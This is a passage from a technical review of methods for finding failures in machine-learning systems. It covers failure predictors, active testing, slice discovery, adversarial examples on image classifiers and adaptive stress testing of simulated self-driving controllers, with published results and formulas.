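The classifier also failed often, so no predictor could find failures more than about 15 times as often as random selection. That limit would be higher on a safer system, but this predictor would not do much better there. It flagged 22.6% of the failures and 5.1% of the successes, so when failures are very rare it would find them only about 4.4 times as often as random selection. It would also rarely have a failure to learn from. If the system failed once per 110,000 runs, as Uesato and colleagues' humanoid did, a training half of 250 would contain a failure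 in about one round out of 440.

There is also no comparison with simply ranking the images by the classifier's own confidence. Classifiers usually output a probability for each class, and the highest of these is a rough measure of confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) ranked test images by this number alone. For an MNIST classifier with an error rate of 1.69%, the AUC was 0.97. Precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was about 48%, or 28 times the error rate. This classifier was larger and more accurate than Moss's, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the difference between 0.97 and 0.71 is large.

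The classifier's confidence could not simply have replaced Moss's predictor. A tester learns the confidence only by running the classifier, and because MNIST is already labelled, the same run shows whether the answer is wrong. But the training runs did produce confidence values, and Moss kept only whether each answer was right or wrong. A predictor trained to estimate confidence could also have learned from the near misses among the 233 successes, which would have removed the need to duplicate failures ten times.

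### Active testing, where labels are the main cost

In many applications, by contrast, labelling images takes more work than running the classifier. A classifier may process a million medical scans quickly, but a doctor has to look at each scan to say whether the answer is right. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed a method for this case. It aims to estimate the classifier's average error from as few labels as possible, so it has to correct for how it chose the images.

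The method uses a surrogate, a second model that predicts what the true label of each image will be. Suppose the classifier calls an image a 7 and the surrogate gives 7 a probability of 60%. The expected error on that image is then 0.4. The tester draws the next image to label at random, with chances proportional to these expected errors, and adds a minimum chance for every image so that none gets an extreme weight. If the m-th label is for an image that had probability q of being drawn, its result gets the weight

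v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where N is the number of images in the pool and M the number of labels the tester can afford. Under uniform sampling q is 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. This is importance sampling adapted to a pool from which the tester never draws the same image twice, and the weighted average is again unbiased.

Kossen and colleagues tried several surrogates. The one that takes the least computation is the classifier itself, which amounts to labelling the images it is least certain about. This gave worse estimates than labelling at random for a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on only 250 pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST set. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and takes less computation to train, did better than every other surrogate on the same task. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the forest making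 different mistakes from the network, so its predictions can differ where the network is confidently wrong.

This result is compatible with Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding that confidence separates errors from correct answers well, because the two experiments measure different things. Kossen and colleagues were estimating the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the classifier was. A few confident mistakes can make up much of the total loss, and a tester who checks the least confident answers first reaches those mistakes last. Kossen and colleagues found that for some images the classifier's own uncertainty underestimated the loss by orders of magnitude. Confidence can therefore help a tester find errors even when it is a poor guide for measuring the loss.

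With full-sized training sets, Kossen and colleagues used an ensemble of networks as the surrogate. To match the precision of random labelling, they needed about a quarter as many labels on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. These figures are medians over 1,000 random test sets, so they are much more reliable than results from a single search.

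The ensemble learned from the classifier's original training data and used none of the test labels. This avoids the overhead that removed most of the saving in the digit search, but a tester given only a black box may not have the training data. Building the surrogate also takes computing time. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) explicitly makes the usual assumption that labelling is the main expense and the others can be ignored, but this becomes doubtful for large models. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) notes that repeatedly retraining surrogates can take a lot of computing, and *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) calls the resources needed to decide which labels to acquire a significant barrier.

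The number of labels saved also depends on the surrogate. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, ran active testing on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. Random labelling gave better estimates on both sets. They think the surrogate tracked the classifier's losses poorly, which would make the weights add noise instead of removing it. Kossen and colleagues used a different classifier and surrogate, so their halving of labels on CIFAR-100 may not carry over to other pairs of models.

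Their own method adds a stand-in for the person who does the labelling. An existing image model, CLIP, guesses the label of every image in the pool, which gives each image a guessed loss g alongside its true loss ℓ. If ḡ is the average guessed loss over the whole pool, the estimate is

(1/M) Σ v · [ℓ − λ(g − ḡ)],

where λ sets how strongly to correct. The correction averages to zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ even if CLIP's guesses are bad. If the guesses are good, they explain much of the variation in the true losses, and less is left for the labels to measure. With the best λ and the same way of choosing images, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 would remove 64% of the variance.

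Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that this beat random labelling on both sets, except on Tiny-ImageNet with a full correction (λ = 1), where the two performed equally well. They also derived confidence intervals, but these become exact only as the number of labels grows. The intervals therefore do not provide a guarantee for a small budget, whereas the bound that Dietrich and colleagues proved does.

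Checking the estimates from such methods requires a reference answer. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) labels the entire pool to get this answer, then repeats the estimate 3,000 times. A researcher can do this with a benchmark, but a tester in the field who could label everything would not need active testing.

### Finding groups of failures

An engineer cannot tell what to fix from a list of 153 misread digits. Moss looked at the highest-scoring digits and at which parts of the image raised the score, but he did not describe any kind of digit that the classifier tends to misread. Researchers who work on slice discovery try to produce such descriptions automatically. A slice is a group of images with something in common, such as chest X-rays without a drain. The researchers look for slices on which the classifier does unusually badly.

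Slice discovery needs a labelled set of images and the classifier's output on each, so the failures are already known when it starts. It therefore saves no runs of the classifier, but a tester could use the groups of images it finds to choose the next batch of tests.

The best-known method is *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). It uses a model like CLIP to convert every image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. It then fits a statistical model that divides the images into clusters, favouring clusters whose members have similar content, the same true label and the same wrong prediction. Because CLIP converts text in the same way, *Domino* can also search thousands of phrases for the one closest to each cluster and use it as a description.

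Testing Domino required classifiers with known weaknesses. The 1,235 test cases were built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, one group was deliberately made rare, given wrong labels, or tied to a misleading cue. Some classifiers were real networks and others were simulated. Domino identified the planted group in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points better than earlier methods. When the weakness came from a misleading cue, the much simpler procedure of sorting the images by true label and predicted label did better.

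With real classifiers, representing images with CLIP rather than the classifier's own internal activations raised precision by nearly 15 percentage points. An autoencoder that learns only to rebuild pixels, like Moss's, may also be a poor basis for predicting failures, because images with similar pixels can differ in what makes them hard. Moss didn't compare his autoencoder with other representations.

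Finding a group is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where a network failed to detect an object. One description was "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description and counted it as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object in general. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

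| Photographs shown to the student | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| Groups from PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Groups from Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The three students who saw each group gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups. More worryingly, a group that looked consistent was no more likely to be a real weakness. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from the two methods.

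Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because these methods look for errors, and so may select the failures from a kind of image that the network usually handles well. A group might contain 15 missed giraffes standing behind trees and omit the hundred that the network detected. The remedy is to test the group's description on images chosen without regard to whether the network fails on them. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) audits a black-box classifier of medical images using written reports and patient data. It includes this comparison in its definition of a cause of error, counting an attribute only if the error rate is much higher among images with it than among images of the same class without it.

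Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, give up black-box testing to get better explanations. Their method needs a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts features that people can understand and then chooses a class from those predictions alone. They group the errors by which features the network got wrong. In one test, the network has to add pairs of MNIST digits from 0 to 3. To plant two weaknesses, they coloured 90% of the (1,1) pairs red, so that the network would rely on the colour, and made (2,2) pairs rare. They took the ten most typical images from each group that a method found and checked how many belonged to the matching planted weakness. CB-SLICE scored between 95% and 100%, and Domino between 41% and 44%.

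The planted test favours CB-SLICE, because the network's list of features already included "red". A tester who doesn't suspect colour would not put it on the list, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse when the list is incomplete. They also found a weakness they had not planted, where the network classified a 3 on the right as a 2 and output 5 instead of 6. Finding unplanted weaknesses is closer to what a tester wants, but they judged these discoveries only by inspection.

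Planted weaknesses are common in this field. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that the standard test sets mostly contain simple misleading cues, such as water behind a water bird, and don't capture the spatial relations that matter for locating objects in a scene. A driving controller's camera system has to locate objects too.

Domino is also limited to the images it is given. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) reports that Domino misses errors caused by a change in conditions if its images come from the same distribution as the training data. The researchers instead tested the classifier on written descriptions, which is possible with CLIP-like models because they represent text and images in the same way. On a set of coloured shapes, they predicted that the classifier would fail on pink triangles, which were absent from its training data, and confirmed this with images.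 Their search does not need an image of a pink triangle, but a person has to choose colour and shape as the attributes to vary.

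## How these failures relate to adversarial examples in image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered to make a classifier fail, whereas Moss's predictor selects images without altering them. Uesato and colleagues cite research on adversarial examples as part of the motivation for their search, and the methods overlap a good deal. But a validator usually learns less about real use from an altered image that fools a classifier than from a failure under realistic conditions.

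### Making an adversarial example with access to the model

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. Let x be the image, y its correct label and δ the change to the pixels. The loss L is a number that rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write the standard problem as

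δ_adv = arg max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε limits the size of the change. Researchers mostly measure that size in one of two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest.
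2. Move all the pixels a small step in that direction.
3. If the total change now exceeds ε, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat from the new image.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) uses 100 such steps, each 1/25 of the limit. In adversarial training, developers run a short version of the attack during learning and teach the network the correct labels for the altered images.

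PGD can get stuck, so a classifier may still have an error within the limit even when PGD finds none. Finding the worst change exactly is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. A validator whose search finds no failures has the same problem, and can use one of their warning signs. If an attacker seems to do worse with more information or freedom than with less, the attack is at fault. Similarly, if a guided search finds fewer failures than random testing, the tester should suspect the search before trusting the controller.

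### Making one without access

A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the classifier's outputs, often with a limit on the number of queries. The attacker can train a substitute network on the same task, use its gradients to make an adversarial example, and try that image on the target. This often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, a property called transferability. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, note that black-box attacks usually rely on transferability.

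Other attacks use no gradients. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for images on which two classifiers confidently disagree. They varied 130 numbers that control an image generator, using an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. In each round, it draws 22 candidates from a normal distribution, scores the resulting images on both classifiers, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. A run could last up to 500 rounds, or 11,000 images. The classifiers had to return probabilities as well as labels, because a label alone would not show whether a candidate was getting closer to a confident disagreement.

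Weakness search is also limited in how many runs it can make, and it also uses a model to reduce the number needed. An attacker's stand-in model imitates the classifier's outputs, while a failure predictor estimates only whether a test will fail. Bayesian optimisation falls between the two, since it models a score for how close each run came to failure. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, used it to attack simulated robots and aircraft. They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score for an untried condition and the uncertainty of that prediction. They then tried the condition with the largest expected improvement.

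### Where the two differ

| | Adversarial attack on a classifier | Weakness search on a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed inputs | Images within ε of a given one | Conditions that the tester thinks could occur |
| Likelihood | Usually ignored within the limit | Ignored in falsification, needed for the most likely failure and the failure probability |
| Correct answer | The original label, which the attacker assumes still applies | A stated requirement, which the simulator checks |
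| Errors over time | One image and one answer | Each action changes what the controller observes next |

The standard limit on attackers is one of several that Gilmer and colleagues describe. In the strictest case, attackers may only make changes nobody could notice. Less restricted attackers may make any change that preserves the content, or submit any input that would not look suspicious. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, and someone trying to unlock a stolen phone has no restrictions.

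Validators restrict the inputs for a different reason, to find failures that could happen. Uesato and colleagues search only within the distribution on which the agent was trained. Xiong and colleagues require "natural" states, so turbulence may push an aircraft off course but an obstacle may not appear from nowhere. Yang and Ozay also exclude starting states from which the surroundings could force a failure whatever the controller did. No controller can avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps out one metre in front of a car travelling at 11.7 m/s, so that collision reveals no weakness in the controller being tested. Working out which states to exclude requires a model of how the vehicle moves, so Yang and Ozay call their setting grey-box.

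A validator needs to know how often an error-causing change would arise by itself, whereas an attacker can choose such a change however rare it is. Even a correct probability density may not be enough to determine that frequency. Kindermans and Staats compared perturbations found by projected gradient descent (PGD) with random Gaussian noise of the same length. The noise model gives both the same density, but the PGD perturbations caused far more errors.

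The choice of inputs also affects how the correct answer is determined. If the change is small, the attacker can assume that a picture of a cat still shows a cat. Without that limit, a person has to look at the picture, which Uesato and colleagues give as the reason researchers have found it hard to move beyond small changes. They argue that simulated control tasks avoid this difficulty because the simulator provides the correct answer. It can detect whether the car hit the wall, so nobody has to label the camera images.

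Reznik and colleagues recruited 64 people for about 20 minutes each at $12 an hour, or roughly $250 for judgments on 1,008 images. Human labels were therefore affordable for the final images, but they would not have been for all the candidates in each run, which numbered up to 11,000. A search that looks for errors directly needs a correct answer for every candidate. A simulator can provide one each time, but the answer is correct only for the simulated world, so a collision that depends on unrealistic tyre grip or lighting is still a false lead.

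### Attacks on a controller's individual frames

An attacker can treat a controller's network like an image classifier and alter each camera frame so that the network picks a different action. Uesato and colleagues contrast their search with two 2017 papers on such attacks, by Huang and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, which let the adversary give a trained agent inputs from outside its training distribution.

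Yang and Ozay give two reasons why changing the network's output doesn't necessarily make the machine fail. A car avoiding an obstacle may do equally well by turning left or right, so an attack that only switches the direction doesn't cause a failure. The attack also relies on the network being well trained, presumably because pushing a bad controller away from its usual command may improve its performance.

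The effect of an image error also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a car steers towards the middle of its lane using a camera estimate of its position. If one altered frame makes the estimate wrong by half a metre, the car moves slightly, then corrects itself using the next frames. If an attacker alters every frame so that the estimate places the car half a metre too far left, the car settles half a metre to the right of the middle. Whether that is a failure depends on the width of the lane. Because errors can persist, Julian and colleagues searched over whole sequences of image changes in their taxiing study. To find out how often image errors cause driving failures, testers have to test the same system for both.

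Xiong and colleagues tested the closed loop by taking a safe run, shifting the machine's state at one moment by at most ε in each coordinate, and letting the controller continue. The shift might represent a bump in the ground. Unlike an altered frame, it moves the machine itself and leaves the sensors accurate. They scored each run by its smallest safety margin, such as the lowest height of a robot's body above the level that counts as falling, and used Bayesian optimisation to search for a shift that made this margin negative.

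The guided search caused failures more often than random shifts for all 20 controllers they tested. The typical gain was about eightfold, but it varied widely:

| Controller | Random shifts that led to failure | Guided shifts that led to failure |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot (TRPO) | 1.71% | 1.97% |
| Running robot (ACKTR) | 0.90% | 14.54% |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 0.38% | 2.00% |
| F-16 aircraft (PPO) | 0.01% | 2.60% |

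The names in brackets are the training methods. The F-16 gain appears to be 260-fold, but 0.01% is rounded, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 170-fold to 520-fold. For the walking and running robots, Xiong and colleagues started with ε = 0.001 and raised it until random shifts had made every controller for that robot fail at least once. This guarantees failures to find, so the results are useful for comparing search methods but do not show how safe the robots would be on real ground. The aircraft test used the benchmark's own range of starting states, a less arbitrary choice.

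### Why a small error rate in noise puts an error nearby

Adversarial examples surprised many researchers because such small changes to an image could make a classifier fail. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that they should be expected in any classifier that sometimes fails on noisy images.

Add an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is linear, a flat plane separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Let d be the distance from the clean image to that plane. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane can push the image across, and this part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ),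 where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

In Ford and colleagues' example, σ = 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 numbers, so the noise typically has length σ√n = 5.54. The nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. In three dimensions, the typical noise length would be only 0.17, so there would be no such gap.

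Reducing the error rate moves the nearest error surprisingly little from the clean image. At one error per billion noisy copies, the formula still gives a distance of 0.60, about a ninth of the typical noise length. A tester could run hundreds of millions of noisy copies without seeing a failure, even though an attacker using the gradient would find one very close to the clean image.

Random changes as large as the attacker's would not find it either. In the 1% example, a change of length 0.5 is more than twice as long as needed to cross the plane if it points straight at it. If the direction is random, almost none of that length points at the plane, and the part that does would have to be about 26 standard deviations from its mean for the change to cross. Choosing the direction therefore matters much more than adding noise.

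The formula also connects two of the validator's tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Under Gaussian noise, the likelihood of a change falls as its length grows, so the nearest error is the most likely failure, and μ is the failure probability. But the noise will almost never produce a failure like the most likely one, because nearly all the noise has a length of about 5.5. Nearly all the failures that do occur are therefore about that far from the clean image. The crosswalk searches by Koren and colleagues cover at least 600 numbers per episode, so their most likely collision may also look very different from a typical one.

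Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how closely the formula fits. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell close to the line for a linear model. In one ImageNet example with σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest image labelled "poodle", and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so a particular mistake can be much farther away than the nearest mistake of any type.

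Adversarial training weakens the relationship. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had its nearest errors farther away than the formula predicts. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes but did no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to its decision boundary being far from flat.

For any classifier, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is provably at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality for a linear boundary. Any defence that pushes errors further than this from noisy images must therefore reduce the error rate in noise. This guarantee does not extend to clean images, where the only evidence is that the tested networks fit the relation for a linear boundary.

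Testing a classifier on noisy images is much easier than searching for the worst change to an image, and it showed that some defences only appeared to work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that make gradients useless to an attacker but don't remove the errors. None of them improved accuracy on noisy images.

However, good results on one kind of disturbance may not carry over to others. At the most severe loss of contrast, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 55% accurate, compared with 86% for an ordinary one, and it was also worse in fog. Image compression had an even larger effect. An ImageNet network trained with noise classified 57% of very noisy images correctly when the noise was added in memory, but only 10% of the published versions, which had been saved as JPEG files, although people can barely see the difference. A simulator that gives the controller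 uncompressed frames could hide a weakness like this.

### Searching only among realistic images

Most adversarial attacks can change any pixel within the limit, so they may produce images that would never occur in use. Kindermans and Staats investigated how many errors remain when the search is restricted to realistic images. Which images count as realistic is hard to define for photographs, so they generated drawings of curves and trained a network to detect whether each curve crosses itself. A code of 1,200 numbers defines each curve, and software draws it as a 60-by-60-pixel image. The software can also check for a crossing, so the correct answer is known for every possible code.

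They could then attack the same network either by changing the pixels, as usual, or by changing the code. Changing the code always produces another curve that the generator could have drawn, and the software recalculates the correct label.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% |
| Attack on the pixels, L2 limit 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Attack on the code, at its most effective size | 94.8% |
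| Attack on the pixels, after training with noise | 92.84% |

Restricting the search to realistic images reduced the error rate from 87% to about 5%. The two attack sizes are in different units, so we can't compare them directly, but Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of code change, the largest 256 times the smallest, and reported the most effective size. Larger changes often altered the correct answer or made the curve easier to read. Training with noise had a similar effect to restricting the search, because the altered pixels then resembled images the network had already seen.

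Ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard cases. Of these mistakes, 53% were no more than the smallest step away from a curve with the opposite label, compared with 6% of all images. The attack on the code found errors that were closer to the boundary between the two labels than typical images are, and many look ambiguous to a person. The attack on the pixels worked almost anywhere, including on curves with a large and obvious crossing.

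An attack that succeeds on nearly every image is not very informative for a validator concerned with real use, because it doesn't identify which conditions are more dangerous than others. A search over conditions such as the pedestrian's position or the angle of the sun finds fewer failures, but an engineer can describe each one and ask how often it occurs. Pixel-level search is still the right test when the tester expects an attacker with access to the camera feed, or a sensor fault that alters pixels as the search does.

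The reduction may not be as large for photographs. Kindermans and Staats trained on 66 million correctly labeled images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has. With about 33,000 training images, the same network got only 89% right without any attack. Training with noise also became less effective at a higher resolution, and they note that it worked much less well when Ford and colleagues tried it on photographs. A controller trained on limited data could therefore have many failures under realistic conditions.

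Reznik and colleagues provide some evidence that such failures are not always excusable. Their search through an image generator produced pictures that most people classified the same way but that pairs of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagreed about. On images designed to make a classifier disagree with one of the other three, the four classifiers matched individual people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched those choices 85% to 87% of the time.

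The near-chance result is partly due to the experiment's design. People chose between two labels, and the two classifiers had given opposite answers, so exactly one of them had to agree with each choice. The average over the four classifiers therefore has to be about 50%, and the finding is that none of them was consistently closer to people than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

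Even this doesn't give an error rate for real photographs, because the search selected images on which robust classifiers disagreed, and each image mixes two classes, such as a lion and a container ship. The result does show that a generator alone doesn't make a search realistic, so a tester who searches through a generator or a simulator still has to check that the resulting scenes could occur.

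### How robust classifiers are in 2026

RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests them with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model for each data set. A limit of 8/255 lets an attack change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

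| Data set and L∞ limit | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary classifier without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The most recent model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the ranking omits any progress made in 2025 or 2026. The best ordinary classifiers also have different architectures from the robust ones, so comparing them exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier robust. Comparing models with the same architecture, Bunzel found that adversarial training on ImageNet reduced ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on average.

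These scores apply to one type of attack at one strength. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a broader benchmark, MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. In the worst case for each model, accuracy was below random guessing. A tester who can freely alter pixels should therefore expect to find errors even in a network built to resist such changes, and learns little from finding one.

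### The dispute over small changes

Gilmer and colleagues object to the many papers that justify defences against small changes as a security measure. A common example in these papers is an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. They reply that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which would work every time, in any light and from any angle, without any knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, and could not find a compelling example.

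They also doubt that the standard measures of size capture what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change under the usual norms. Some changes of equal L2 size are obvious and others are hard to spot. A defence that holds for changes up to size ε may therefore fail against a larger change that people would find just as subtle.

The noise results, from a paper with Ford and Gilmer as joint first authors, provide the best argument on the other side. If nearby errors and errors in noise have the same cause, robustness to small changes matters even without an attacker, because cameras produce noise. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved average accuracy over a standard set of image corruptions, although it reduced accuracy in fog and low contrast. They also argue that a system that fails on randomly corrupted images is already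 insecure. This is a good reason to study small changes, but it does not make the stop-sign scenario more convincing. Ford and colleagues recommend that researchers report results on ordinary corruptions as well.

Another defence of the research is that robust networks may process images more as people do. Reznik and colleagues cite several experiments in which images designed to change an adversarially trained network's response also changed human judgments or activity in monkeys' brains. They accept these findings but point out that a partial resemblance could explain them. Gilmer and colleagues do not object to research done for this reason, since they criticise only papers that claim to improve security.

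For validation, the loss of accuracy favours the argument of Gilmer and colleagues, who question whether anyone would want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads more unaltered signs. Bunzel's comparison suggests that this trade-off is real. Noise and compression are still worth testing at the levels the actual camera produces. A car also has to cope with signs that have blown over or were never put up, and with pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs. Its designers therefore need a control system that stays safe when the classifier is wrong, and they can test that only by running the whole car, in simulation or on a road.

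## Experiments in simulation: searching for disturbances that lead to failure

Testers who simulate a whole car or aircraft can let a learning program choose the disturbances. The best-known method is adaptive stress testing (AST). It leaves the controller unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to train a second program, which controls the surroundings, to find the most likely way to make the controller fail. Lee and colleagues introduced AST in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and Sitorus and colleagues still include it among their methods for testing ships.

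### How adaptive stress testing works

AST asks very little of the simulator. Julian and colleagues list four functions:

- Initialize(s) loads a starting state s.
- Step(s, a) advances the simulation by one time step under the disturbance a.
- IsTerminal(s) reports whether the run is over, for example because time has run out.
- IsFailure(s) reports whether s is a failure.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) lists only three functions, because its Step function also reports failures. Replaying the same disturbances reproduces a run, so the search program can return to any point in the run without reading the simulator's internal state.

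AST looks for the most likely failure, and the likelihood of a sequence of disturbances is the product p(a₀)p(a₁)p(a₂)…. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The reward at each step is

- log p(a), if the run continues,
- 0, if the state is a failure,
- −α − βd, if the run ends without a failure,

where d measures how far the run was from failing, such as the final distance between the car and the pedestrian.

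The log p(a) term penalises each disturbance, and penalises unusual ones more. Summed over a run, these penalties give the log-likelihood of the whole sequence. A failure has a reward of 0, so it adds no further penalty. The penalty α is large, so that even a very unlikely failure scores better than no failure. The term βd gives a near miss a better score than a wide one, which helps early on, when the search has not yet caused a collision. It cannot change the ranking of failures, since only runs without a failure receive it. Koren and colleagues set α to 10,000 and β to 1,000 per metre for their crosswalk. A run that ends with the pedestrian 2 m from the car therefore loses 12,000 points at the end, while the lowest score they report for a collision is −161.

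They also replaced log p(a) with −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from its expected value in standard deviations. Suppose either one disturbance with M = 2 or two with M = 1 would cause a collision. Under a normal distribution, each disturbance lowers the log-likelihood by M²/2, so the single disturbance lowers it by 2 and the pair by 1, which makes the pair more likely. With the replacement reward, the single disturbance scores −1.10 and the pair −1.39, so the search favors the less likely failure.

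### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning at a crosswalk

Two methods are common for maximising the reward. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried, one run at a time:

1. Start at the initial state and follow branches already in the tree. At each state s, take the disturbance a with the largest Q(s, a) + c√(ln N(s)/N(s, a)), where Q is the estimated total reward from there on and N counts visits. The second part is large for disturbances that the search has rarely tried.
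2. Add a new disturbance whenever s has fewer than kN(s)^b branches, so that states the search visits often get more options.
3. From the new state, finish the run with random disturbances and record the total reward.
4. Use that total to update Q and N along the path.

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network that takes the current state and outputs an average disturbance. The program draws the actual disturbance from a normal distribution centred on that average, runs a batch of simulations, and adjusts the network's weights to make disturbances that earned more reward more likely. The network can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones, whereas the tree treats every state separately.

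Koren and colleagues compared the two on their simulated car. They measured the computation each needed by counting calls to Step, the slowest part of the program.

| Pedestrians and starting position | Tree search, Step calls as published | Tree search, Step calls per run | Deep learning, Step calls | Tree search, reward | Deep learning, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from mid-lane | 491 million | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
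| One, 4 m from mid-lane | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two, from opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

They conclude that deep learning needs less than 1% of the calls that tree search does, but the published share in the second row is 43%. They also multiplied the tree-search counts, but not the deep-learning counts, by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the results. Per run, deep learning needed about a sixth as many calls as tree search in the first case, 43 times as many in the second, and a sixteenth as many in the third. The tree-search count stops at the first collision, so it doesn't include the effort of improving on that collision.

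The rewards are better evidence for deep learning, which found a more likely collision in all three cases. Part of the gap arose because tree search picked one random-number seed that set both the pedestrians' movements and all the sensor errors. It therefore could not keep a good movement while setting the errors to zero. With the sensor errors removed, the tree-search rewards would have been −71, −15 and −104.

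Of the three collisions, only the second revealed a fault in the car, which ignored the pedestrian until they had stepped into the road. In the first and third, the pedestrian turned and walked into the car's path. Koren and colleagues note that the car would probably hit a pedestrian who held course from the position in the second case, so a single run without disturbances might have revealed the same fault. They suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame.

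The deep-learning version also needed to read the simulator's state and had to train again for every starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer removed both limits with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of its earlier disturbances and takes the starting conditions as an input. They varied five starting conditions, including the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, and split each range in two, giving 32 regions. Running the older programs from the centre of each region took 32 searches, and splitting each range in three would have required 243.

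The new network, trained once on the whole range, found a collision in all 32 regions when it could start anywhere within them. When it had to start from the centre of each region, it found collisions from 25 of the 32 centres. Recurrent networks, each trained on a single centre, found collisions from 30, the older networks from 29, and tree search from 21. At least 30 centres therefore allow a collision, so the new network missed at least five and tree search at least nine. A tester who used only one of these two methods would have wrongly marked the centres it missed as free of collisions.

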